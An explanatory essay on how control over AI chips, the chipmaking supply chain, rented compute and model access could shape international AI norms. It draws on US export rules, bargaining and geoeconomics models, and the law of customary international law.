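# How control of AI chips, computing power and model access can shape international AI norms

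## What is controlled, and what counts as an international norm?

The most capable artificial intelligence systems run on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Developers use the chips to train a model, which means fitting its internal numbers (the weights) to a large amount of data, and the model needs chips again whenever someone uses it. The processing power that chips provide is usually called compute. Very few firms can make the chips, or the machines that make the chips, and those firms answer to a handful of governments. Whoever holds such a position has supply control, which is the ability to grant, condition or withdraw something that others need.

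An international norm is a shared expectation about how states or firms should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. Controlling supply does not automatically create a norm, because refusing to sell can limit what a buyer owns without changing anyone's view of what the buyer should do.

### The supply chain, stage by stage

Making an AI chip starts with its design, and the leading designers are American. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, counts Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon as the four largest. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to outside customers, while Google and Amazon build theirs largely for their own data centres. A designer can refuse to sell to a customer, and the US government can forbid the sale. Designers also depend on chip-design software, which its makers can withhold.

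Lithography machines then print the design onto silicon. An archived guide by MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, names the Dutch firm ASML as the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each costs over $150 million and takes about 18 months to build. This stage is a chokepoint in the strict sense, meaning that it has very few suppliers and no quick substitute. ASML can refuse a sale, and the Dutch government, which licenses its exports, can block one. A state that wants a rule may therefore depend on another state to apply it. In October 2023 the United States widened its own equipment controls in what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes as an apparent attempt to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions. By November 2026 some US lawmakers wanted to compel both countries to match American limits, according to Global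 News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

The next stage is fabrication, which takes place in foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea control access to the fabrication of advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the core wafers for the four big designers.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a single base. A shortage of any of these parts holds up the whole chip, which is why the US government controls memory separately. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most American export controls, added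 certain high-bandwidth memory to its restrictions.

Like the United States, China can restrict the chip supply chain, but at an earlier stage, by withholding materials that semiconductor makers use. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for chip curbs, and suspended the ban a year later during a trade truce. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the pause now runs to 27 January 2027.

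Chips become useful once an operator installs them in a data centre, and many operators rent out the computing power. Renting is a form of remote access, which means using chips or a model over a network without possessing them. The operator can refuse a tenant, the host government can refuse the operator permission to run the data centre, and the chip seller can refuse to supply the chips in the first place.

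The last stage of the chain is the model itself. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can keep the weights on its own servers and send customers only the answers, which lets it refuse a customer, a country or a type of request. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that power, because anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. US regulations briefly covered this stage directly. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, leaving the decision at this stage mostly with developers.

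### How an export licence reaches a foreign factory

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending a listed item or technology to certain places, users or uses. The current American rules on AI chips cover all three. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that sellers already needed a licence to supply about 40 countries, and to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, wherever that company took delivery. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of places, with an exclusion for American-owned recipients. It also began requiring a licence for use in data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

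US export controls can cover items that are neither American nor shipped from America. Under the foreign direct product rule, a good made abroad falls under US licensing if its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese foundry that uses American tools can therefore need US permission to ship to a customer in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a case in which BIS blacklisted two Chinese groups involved in advanced chip development, 13 entities in all. Foundries anywhere then needed a BIS licence before sending them the chips they had ordered. According to National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made AI chip that falls under the US regulations stays under them after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

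China's foreign ministry calls this "long-arm jurisdiction". Whether or not the complaint is justified, an American licensing rule is one country's domestic law with effects abroad. This matters for norms because foreign firms may comply fully with the rule without their governments ever having agreed that it is a good one.

### Goods and services

Once a chip leaves the seller, the buyer can resell it, move it or run it for years. The seller can then do little except refuse support and further orders. Regulators also find it much easier to block the next shipment than to remove chips already installed in another country. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using advanced chips, "until further notice".

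Rented compute and model access are services, so the supplier keeps the hardware. It can see who pays and how much they use, and it can close an account, which is far easier than recovering a shipped chip. But it may not be able to see what a customer is doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that it is probably difficult to classify a chip's activity from non-invasive measures such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it.

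American law used to restrict the sale of AI chips much more strictly than the sale of computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold compute to China.

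The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade by controlling the hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", BIS's measure of the combined power of all the chips involved. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* converts the threshold into 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of its newer B200s. An exporter that is aware of a high probability of such use counts as knowing, and a data centre's failure to provide enough information about its customers counts against the exporter unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. An operator that starts serving such customers above the threshold after the sale needs its own licence, and those already doing so got 90 days to obtain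 one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the licence requirement also covers remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, so the control on chips partly covers model access too.

BIS's authority to do all this is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers, and that Congress has not enacted the bill. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule already covered cases where a restricted company is the main user of a data centre.

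Tracking technology is making chips a little more like a service. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers must use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The seller can't get a chip back by locating it, but can learn sooner when to stop shipping.

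### Denial and conditional supply

A government can use the same licensing office for two different policies, denial and conditional supply. Under denial, it refuses supply whatever the recipient does. Under conditional supply, it supplies recipients who accept stated terms and cuts off those who break them. Denial may keep a rival weaker, but it gives the rival no reason to change its conduct.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a "presumption of denial" with case-by-case review for exports of some chips to China. The Bureau attached conditions: a cap on volume, third-party testing of the chips, customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use, and a list of remote users. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance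 sent back edits to the proposed conditions, according to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the edits.

Those terms concern where the chips go and who uses them, not how a buyer tests its models or what it releases. Controlling supply doesn't determine which conditions a supplier sets. The supplier could instead ask for commitments on testing and release, for market access, or for lighter regulation of its own firms.

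Conditions can also apply to governments. When BIS reviews licences for the five newly listed countries, it will weigh how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, as National Law Review notes. If Malaysia tightens its export control law, Malaysian buyers are therefore more likely to get licences. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

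A policy's official label does not always show how officials apply it. Case-by-case review amounts to denial if officials refuse every case, and a presumption of denial leaves room for exceptions. The test is whether a recipient that complies can realistically expect to get the chips.

### Four forms a norm can take

- Common practice is what most actors do, with no promise behind it. AI developers, for instance, were publishing safety-test results alongside new models before any law required it.
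- Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as the principles on AI that members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.
- A treaty term binds the states that join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material.
- Customary international law arises from general state practice accepted as law. National courts treat a serving foreign head of state as immune from prosecution, though no general treaty grants that immunity.

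The differences matter most when a state wants to leave. It can drop a common practice without explanation, while abandoning soft law does some harm to its reputation. It can leave a treaty through the exit clauses. Customary international law binds even states that never signed a treaty, with narrow exceptions, but it requires states to believe that the law demands the behaviour (lawyers call this *opinio juris*). A government that complies only to get chips may not believe this.

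Treaties to control AI supply have so far only been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs would hold back states outside the agreement, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses would encourage states to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

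### From a chokepoint to a norm

A supplier that wants to turn its position into a lasting rule has to get through four steps:

1. Control of supply: it holds something that others need and cannot quickly replace.
2. A condition: it ties supply to some conduct, in terms that recipients can understand and meet.
3. Adoption: other governments or firms make the condition their own, in their laws, contracts or agreements.
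4. Survival: the rule stays in force after the supplier's hold weakens, for example because a rival starts selling a good substitute.

The AI Diffusion Rule shows how early an attempt to shape norms can stop. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how Washington used its control to offer the most advanced models and large chip clusters to those willing to accept safety and security measures. Most of the obligations were due to start on 15 May 2025, but that same month BIS announced that it would not enforce them, so other governments hardly had a chance to adopt anything.

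A government can obey another state's rule without adopting it as a norm. Two days after BIS released its remote-access rule, Malaysia said that data centres in the country must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). This was obedience to US law, and it would become adoption if Malaysia wrote its own requirement that data centres check who owns their customers. The norm would survive if Malaysia kept that requirement once Chinese chips could fill its data centres.

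Nobody can observe whether a rule outlasts a supplier's control while that control is still strong, so it makes sense to study older technologies where it has already weakened. Even there, a rule's survival is only partial evidence of the supplier's influence, since governments may have wanted the rule anyway. What they did before the supplier attached its condition, and the reasons they gave for the change, help show whether the pressure mattered.

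## How does control of supply give power over another's conduct?

A supplier has power over a buyer if the buyer will act against its own wishes to keep the supply. The economist Albert Hirschman gave this idea its modern form in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He had in mind the economic pressure that Nazi Germany had put on its neighbours before the Second World War.

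Hirschman argued that ordinary trade can create power without anyone planning it. When a large country trades with a small one, both gain, but the trade usually makes up much more of the small country's economy. If the trade stops, the small country suffers more and has more trouble finding another partner, so the large country can ask for favours. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) dates the modern study of geoeconomics from Hirschman's book. Geoeconomics is the use of a country's economic strength to influence foreign governments and firms.

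*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) uses bargaining theory to show that lopsided dependence alone gives the stronger side no political influence. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to a buyer and the only seller already charges 100. The buyer would lose nothing by walking away, so it won't change its laws to keep the deal. If the seller's government wants the law changed, someone on the seller's side has to give up part of the price. On this view, a state that already gets the best possible terms from its trade can gain political influence only by accepting worse ones.

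Germany did pay its eastern neighbours more than world prices, though Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary. By 1978, in *Beyond asymmetry*, he had his own doubts about how much influence trade gives. The bargaining objection seems right to measure dependence by what the buyer still gains after paying. For AI chips, this means that raising the price to increase profit reduces influence, because the buyer then has less to lose if the seller's government cuts it off.

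### Hubs that can watch and hubs that can block

Hirschman was mostly concerned with pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at networks in which most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. They argue that these hubs grow for commercial reasons. Newcomers join the network that already has the most members, which makes it more useful, and eventually leaving only makes sense if many others leave at the same time. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it to coerce others, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

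Such a state can gain two kinds of advantage. The panopticon effect is the ability to collect information from whatever passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it. Weaponized interdependence means using either advantage to coerce others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term to cover any "actor" in a suitable position, which could include firms as well as states.

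To exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that can give orders to those who run it. Farrell and Newman give the example of the internet. The United States could monitor other countries by making American companies hand over data, but it had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off. With AI chips the position is almost the reverse. BIS has a well-established power to stop a shipment, but its authority over remote access is in dispute and the tools for locating exported chips are new.

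The theory also has limits that matter for AI. Farrell and Newman point out that the oil market has too many sellers to have a single point of control, and that states sharing control of the hubs may have to coordinate. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) warns against calling every shortage a chokepoint. For example, a shortage of skilled workers can slow a whole industry, but there is usually no single place where someone could cut off the supply.

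### How much can a supplier demand?

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model these ideas. A target complies only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing, a condition economists call the participation constraint. The supplier can make refusing worse with a threat or complying better with a promise. Either way, the most it can demand is the gap between the target's payoffs from complying and refusing.

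A supplier can gain power over another country suddenly. During the Suez crisis, when speculators were selling the pound, the United States threatened to withhold support for it unless Britain withdrew its troops from the canal. Britain agreed to withdraw rather than face a currency crisis.

For a threat to stop selling, Clayton and colleagues derive how much the target stands to lose:

loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

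Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on goods the supplier can cut off. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. The formula applies when σ is above 1. β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how output responds when producers increase all their inputs together. The loss is in logarithmic units of output.

If σ rises from 2 to 5, the loss falls to a quarter because producers can switch more easily. An increase in the supplier's share, Ω, adds much more to the loss when that share is already high. With σ at 2 and β close to 1, raising Ω from zero to 10% adds about 0.11 to the loss, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds about 0.69, more than six times as much. When σ is 1 or less, producers can't replace a lost input at all, so losing any one input stops production.

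The formula is crude because it applies the same σ to every input, while a country may spend far less on AI chips than on fuel and still find the chips harder to replace. But the point about substitutes holds for particular inputs too. Clayton and colleagues note that withholding ASML's lithography machines from China is a powerful threat only as long as China can't buy or build close substitutes.

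A supplier can also combine threats. If it sells chips, provides banking services and lends money to the same country, it can make all three depend on one condition. This could matter a good deal for AI because *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) estimates that American power rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. A country that accepts a condition attached to chips may therefore do so only partly because it fears losing them.

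A powerful state can press firms or their governments. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare the two and find that pressing firms lets the state exploit the difference between what an action costs a firm and what it is worth to the state. A data-centre operator might agree to check its customers because the checks cost it little, even if they are worth a great deal to Washington. Pressing the operator's government gives up some of that advantage, but that government can bind firms that Washington can't reach. This reach is a strong reason to bargain with governments when trying to establish a norm, even if firms are easier to pressure.

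### A worked example

In practice, the recipient has to guess what will happen if it complies and if it refuses, whereas the models so far mostly assume that it knows. The following inequality is a simple illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from any of the works above.

Let V be the value of access to the recipient after it has paid the price, and O the value of its next-best option. Let C be the cost of complying. The chance of supply is a if the recipient complies and s if it doesn't. A recipient that complies can expect aV + (1 − a)O − C. One that refuses can expect sV + (1 − s)O. Subtracting the second from the first shows that compliance pays when

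(a − s)(V − O) ≥ C

The first bracket is contingency, or how much more likely the recipient is to get the supply if it complies. The second is dependence, or how much worse off the recipient would be with its next-best option. Their product is the largest burden the supplier can impose before the recipient does better by refusing.

| Situation | Dependence (V − O) | Chance if it complies (a) | Chance if it refuses (s) | Highest cost it will accept |
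|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady policy, poor substitutes | 40 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 28 |
| Erratic policy, poor substitutes | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Steady policy, good substitutes | 15 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| Denial | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supply to everyone | 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In this example, erratic policy reduces the supplier's influence slightly more than the arrival of good substitutes does. Governments worry a lot about rivals catching up, which they can only delay, but they largely control how consistent their licensing is.

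The bottom two rows show why we can infer little about a supplier's influence from its control of a chokepoint. Selling to everyone gives a buyer no more incentive to comply than denying it supply does, because in either case complying doesn't change what the buyer can get.

Information about violations matters because it affects s, the chance that a violator is still supplied. Suppose the supplier catches a share d of violators, cuts them off, and treats the rest as if they had complied. Contingency is then a × d, where a is the chance that a recipient who complies is supplied. With a at 0.9 and dependence at 40, a supplier that catches half the violators can demand terms costing up to 18, and one that catches 80% can demand up to 28.8. So the panopticon effect can strengthen the chokepoint effect. Counting chips in a building is much easier than finding out whether the tenant tested its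 model properly, so a condition on testing might get less compliance even if it cost the recipient no more.

### Pride, politics and counter-threats

C can depend on how the supplier makes the demand, although the inequality treats it as fixed. A leader who would quietly accept a condition may refuse it after a public ultimatum, because giving in would then be humiliating. Adding pride to C doesn't really solve the problem, since nobody outside the government knows how much to add.

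Domestic politics also complicates V and O. A chip embargo that hurts a country as a whole may benefit its own chip makers, and if they influence the government, it will value access less than the market does. In a shortage, the government can value access more than the market does, because voters or powerful industries blame it for running out. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* raises both possibilities, and adds that the side that needs a deal less may still be more impatient to get one. An American president facing an election might want an agreement sooner than a Chinese leader who needs the chips more.

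Targets can also retaliate. China did so with gallium and other materials. When Western governments threatened to cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main international payment-messaging service, Dmitry Medvedev warned that Russia's reaction would be "without limits". A counter-threat doesn't change the recipient's dependence, but it makes the supplier less willing to carry out its own threat. The recipient can then expect to be supplied even if it refuses, so s goes up.

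Even without retaliation, cutting off a customer costs the supplier money, which gives others reason to doubt the threat. Clayton and colleagues argue that the supplier's concern for its reputation makes the threat credible. A supplier that lets one violator off may have trouble enforcing its terms with all the others, so it can be worth accepting a loss today. Reputation does more to make threats credible for a government that expects to deal with many recipients over many years than for one that wants a single concession.

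### Why would a recipient trust the supplier?

A recipient can believe a supplier's threat and still refuse to comply if it expects to be punished anyway. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined this assurance problem in a 2024 article on coercion. The more readily a supplier shows that it can cut recipients off, the harder it is for them to believe its promise to spare those who comply.

In the inequality, doubt about the promise lowers a. With dependence at 40, a supplier whose customers doubt its promises (a = 0.5, s = 0.2) can demand terms that burden the customer by up to 12. A supplier whose customers trust its promises but can easily smuggle (a = 0.9, s = 0.6) has the same limit. Governments usually respond to disappointing results by tightening enforcement, which is the right remedy in the second case but does much less in the first.

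The recipient may doubt a promise of supply for several reasons. It may suspect that the supplier wants it weak and will find a new reason to refuse no matter what it does. It may also trust the present government but not the next one, and Washington gave some reason for such distrust when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule and abandoned it within months. Long supply chains add to the doubt because any government that controls an essential stage can stop the supply, so the promise holds only if all of them cooperate. With five such stages, each with an independent 95% chance of delivering, the chance of getting the finished product is only about 77%.

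Compliance may also weaken the recipient's position. Suppose access is worth 100 and the next-best option, a domestic chip industry, is worth 60. The supplier asks the recipient to close that industry down. If it does, its next-best option might fall to 40. Dependence would then rise from 40 to 60, and with contingency still at 0.7 the supplier could demand further concessions worth up to 42 to the recipient. A government that foresees this will count the later demands against accepting the first one. I expect conditions that leave the recipient's alternatives alone, such as customer checks or safety tests, to cause this problem less often.

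A supplier can make its promise more believable by giving up some of its freedom. It can deliver part of the goods in advance, or let an outside body decide whether the recipient has complied. Hirschman went further and wanted states to hand part of their control over trade to an international institution. But a supplier that can't easily break its promise may also find it hard to punish a real violation.

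The same trade-off appears in the choice between selling chips and renting out compute. A recipient that has the chips in its possession can be much surer of keeping its computing power, at least until the chips become obsolete, but it has less reason to keep complying. If the supplier rents out compute instead, its threat to cut off access is stronger, but its promise to maintain access is weaker. It isn't obvious which arrangement would give the supplier more influence overall.

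### Rivals with easier terms

Now suppose a second supplier offers chips worth 90 to the recipient, against 100 for the original supplier's, and attaches no conditions. The recipient's next-best option rises from 60 to 90, and its dependence falls from 40 to 10. With contingency at 0.7, the first supplier can now demand only terms that burden the recipient by 7 or less. A rival's chip can therefore be somewhat worse and still let the recipient refuse a condition, as long as the recipient would lose less from using the worse chip than from accepting the condition.

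If the rival attaches the same condition, a recipient that refuses is back to 60, and the limit returns to 28. Both suppliers may prefer this outcome, but each can also win customers by quietly relaxing its terms, as nuclear suppliers did. In their 2015 work on nuclear non-proliferation, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the remedy as collusion. Like firms fixing a price, the suppliers have to keep to common terms even though each could gain by breaking them. One way to organise this is a supplier group, in which states agree to apply the same export conditions.

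Whether such an agreement holds depends partly on how much its members care about the future. Suppose two suppliers split a market, and each earns 10 a year plus a benefit worth 5 from having the rule in place. If one drops the condition, it takes the whole market for a year and earns 20, but loses the benefit of the rule. The other then drops the condition too, and both go back to earning 10, with no rule. The first supplier gains 5 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year, so dropping the condition is worthwhile only if it gives all the later years together less weight than the present one.

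Collusion is harder than that suggests. The suppliers have to notice cheating, which is difficult when contracts are private, and each must believe that the other won't cheat first. A newcomer with no customers is a particular problem because it has no market share to protect. The established suppliers may have to offer it sales or technology to bring it in, and in AI that newcomer may be the country they wanted to restrain.

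Who must agree to a condition on supply depends on who else could supply the buyer. A buyer refused by one maker of high-bandwidth memory can try the other two, so a condition enforced through memory alone needs all three. Because ASML has a monopoly on its machines, the Dutch government could impose a condition through that company alone, but only while the monopoly lasts and the machines remain useful.

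### Why targets diversify

A government that thinks a supplier may use its position against it can act before any threat is made. It can subsidise a domestic producer, build up stocks or buy from someone else at a higher price. Clayton and colleagues call this anti-coercion policy. It is costly because economies of scale make the dominant supplier cheaper and better than the alternatives.

But a little diversification may give a lot of protection. In the formula above, a target that reduces its exposure from 90% to 80% cuts its potential loss by about 0.69, as much as it would by going from 50% to zero. A government might therefore be content to keep buying most of its chips from America as long as it had a modest second source. So the supplier's influence can shrink much faster than its sales.

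When many countries diversify at once, the result is worse for everyone than it needs to be, because each considers its own security and ignores how its departure makes the shared network less useful to those who remain. Clayton and colleagues find that uncoordinated diversification breaks up trade and finance inefficiently, but they estimate that countries could get much of the security with little fragmentation by concentrating on the inputs that the great powers dominate.

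According to *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, threats to stop buying or selling lead firms to move production home in advance, while offers of an extra benefit have a weaker effect of this kind. Losing a bonus only returns the target to where it started, so it has less to insure against. A supplier that wants to keep its influence should therefore probably offer something new, such as early access to a better chip, rather than threaten a supply the recipient already relies on. This distinction may fade over time, because after a few years of early access the recipient will have built its plans around it, and losing it will feel much like any other cut-off.

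### From compliance to a lasting rule

The inequality explains why a recipient might obey, but a norm has to outlast the supplier's control. When a good substitute arrives, V − O falls towards zero, and the whole left-hand side falls with it. The recipient will then keep the rule only if C has fallen to zero or below, meaning that the rule is no burden or that the recipient has come to prefer having it.

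Recipients may keep a rule even after they are free to drop it. Much of the cost of a rule comes at the beginning, when a government sets up an agency and firms change their systems. Once a company has paid for customer checks, it may lobby to keep the law so that its competitors face the same requirement. The rule may also bring benefits that no country could get alone. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2023) describes the dominant power as a global enforcer that adds value to the world economy but also destroys some by bending outcomes in its own favour. I expect recipients to keep the rules that add value and to drop those that bend outcomes in the dominant power's favour as soon as they can.

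Political scientists distinguish relational power, which means getting someone to take a particular action, from structural power, which means setting the rules under which everyone acts. Structural power can last with little further coercion. A supplier that uses its influence to seek one-off concessions may get them but have established no rules by the time it loses that influence.

Testing any of this on real cases carries a risk of circular reasoning. If a country refused, one can always say afterwards that C must have been high. It is better to estimate the cost beforehand, from what the government had already offered or rejected without pressure, and to check the other terms separately. The theory then gives these conditions to look for:

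1. The recipient's next-best option was much worse and stayed so for years. What refused buyers managed to build or buy instead is the best evidence.
2. Supply followed conduct. Those who complied received it, those who refused lost it, and others could see the difference.
3. The supplier could detect violations of the particular condition it had set.
4. The condition cost the recipient less than contingency times dependence. Demands that touch a government's survival or basic security should fail even where dependence is high.
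5. Other capable suppliers applied similar terms, or could not offer a substitute good enough to make refusal worthwhile.
6. Carrying out the threat was affordable for the supplier, including the lost sales and any retaliation.
7. By the time substitutes arrived, agencies, firms or voters in the recipient country had their own reasons to keep the rule. Where they did not, the rule should have lapsed soon afterwards.

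## When does a supplier's condition become international law?

A supplier's condition can become international law in two main ways. States can write it into a treaty, or it can become custom if they generally follow it out of a sense of obligation. Custom would be more useful to a supplier because it also binds states that never signed anything, but it is much harder to establish.

### What custom requires

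The standard guide is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. A customary rule needs both a general practice, meaning what states do, and acceptance of that practice as law, or *opinio juris*. Governments often roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but they don't think the law obliges them to, so this is only a habit. A rule that many states believe in but hardly any follow is only an aspiration. Each element needs its own evidence, so a lawyer can't infer that states accept a rule as law just because they follow it.

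The practice must be widespread, representative and fairly consistent, though not every state has to take part and some can break the rule. It can include laws, court decisions, official statements and even deliberate inaction. There is no minimum duration. But other states have to know about the practice, so licence terms that an exporter and a foreign government agree in secret can't contribute to custom until other states learn of them.

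To establish a customary rule, a lawyer has to look at what the states most involved in the activity do. The Commission calls these states "specially affected". For a rule on foreign investment, they are the countries that export capital and those that receive it. By analogy, a rule about AI chips would need support from countries that buy chips and host data centres, as well as from the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The Commission adds that the term does not refer to a state's relative power, so a few suppliers can't create customary law for everyone else merely because they control the chokepoints.

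A state can also stay outside a customary rule if it objects while the rule is still forming, but not once the rule exists. This "persistent objector" must state its objection clearly, make it known to other states, and maintain it afterwards. If a significant number of states object early enough, the rule may never form.

The International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969) show how demanding the test is. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along equidistance lines, on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards, these lines would have left West Germany a small share. A 1958 convention contained the equidistance rule, but West Germany had not ratified it, so its neighbours argued that the rule had become custom.

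The court disagreed. The two neighbours had pointed to about fifteen boundaries based on equidistance. More than half of those states had joined the convention or soon would, so they were presumably just applying it. The others could have had practical reasons for using the method, and the judges found "not a shred of evidence" that these states thought the law required it. Even many more examples would not have been enough without such evidence.

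### Do states that comply to keep their supply accept the rule as law?

Suppose twenty governments require data centres to check who owns their customers, because the United States won't otherwise license chips for those data centres. Depending on which governments took part, the practice might be general enough for customary international law, but it isn't obvious that the governments would have *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice.

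One answer is that a supplier's conditions don't become international law. According to the United Nations International Law Commission's commentary, a practice that states follow solely out of political expediency or convenience creates no custom. A government that would drop the supplier's checks tomorrow if it could get the chips without them evidently thinks it is free to choose. The Commission also treats conduct that heavily burdens a state, or goes against its clear interests, as better evidence that the state accepts a practice as law. Here the state receives chips in return for complying, which is enough to explain why it complies.

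The other answer relies on the word "solely". States usually have several motives, and a government that first complied to keep its supply may later see the rule as binding. Lawyers can't observe what a government believes, so they look at what it says in public, in diplomatic letters, in court and when it introduces a law. If the twenty governments declared that international law requires the checks, those declarations would still count, whatever the original reason for adopting the checks. Many older customary rules also developed among states of very unequal power.

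Silence is harder to interpret. A state's failure to protest can count as acceptance if it knew about the practice, was able to react and had reason to. But the Commission wants to be sure that the silence has no cause unrelated to legality. Fear of losing access to chips is such a cause, so if a supplier frightens its customers into silence, their silence is weaker evidence that they agree.

The first answer seems right about mere compliance, and the second about what governments may later say and do. If a country applied the same checks to data centres full of Chinese chips, where Washington has no licence to withhold, that would suggest it was not applying them only to get a licence. The Commission reasons similarly that when a state follows a treaty rule that does not bind it, this may be evidence that it accepts the rule as law. But the country might simply think the checks are good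 policy, so a lawyer would still want its government to say that they are a legal duty.

### Why a firm's terms of service cannot make custom

A large AI developer can change its terms for customers in dozens of countries overnight, which very few governments could do. But according to the United Nations commission, the conduct of transnational corporations neither creates nor expresses customary international law. If every developer banned the use of its models to design pathogens, and every customer obeyed, the ban would still not be custom, because the customers would be following a contract and no state would have acted.

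The firms could still have an indirect effect, because the Commission accepts that private conduct can stimulate or record what states do. If the developers' ban led thirty parliaments to pass similar laws, those laws would count as state practice, but the developers' terms of service still would not. The developers' published records might help to show how governments enforced the laws. A lawyer would also have to ask whether the parliaments thought international law required the ban, which they usually don't when they copy a sensible idea from industry.

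The guidance a government gives to private companies is state practice. If an American official tells Nvidia which customers to check, the instruction counts, although Nvidia's checks don't. But a company does act for the state when it uses governmental authority that national law has given it, as a state-owned cloud provider would if it could issue licences. State ownership alone would probably not be enough.

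### Two unilateral claims that became law

A single state can start a customary rule. On 28 September 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States controlled the natural resources of the continental shelf off its coast, the shallow seabed that extends from the land. Britain and Venezuela had already divided the seabed of the Gulf of Paria in 1942, but the International Court of Justice gave Truman's proclamation "special status" because lawyers soon came to regard it as the starting point of the law on the subject. Before 1945, theories differed about who had rights over the shelf. Truman's version, in which the coastal state has natural and exclusive rights, prevailed and went into the 1958 convention on the continental shelf.

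Other governments adopted the claim because any country with a coast could make it too, and oil companies were learning to drill further out. It also took little from anyone else, since the waters above the shelf remained open to foreign ships. In terms of the bargaining inequality, adopting the rule was a net gain for most coastal states, so nobody had to threaten them. Some might well have claimed their shelves without Truman's example, so it is hard to say how much he influenced the result.

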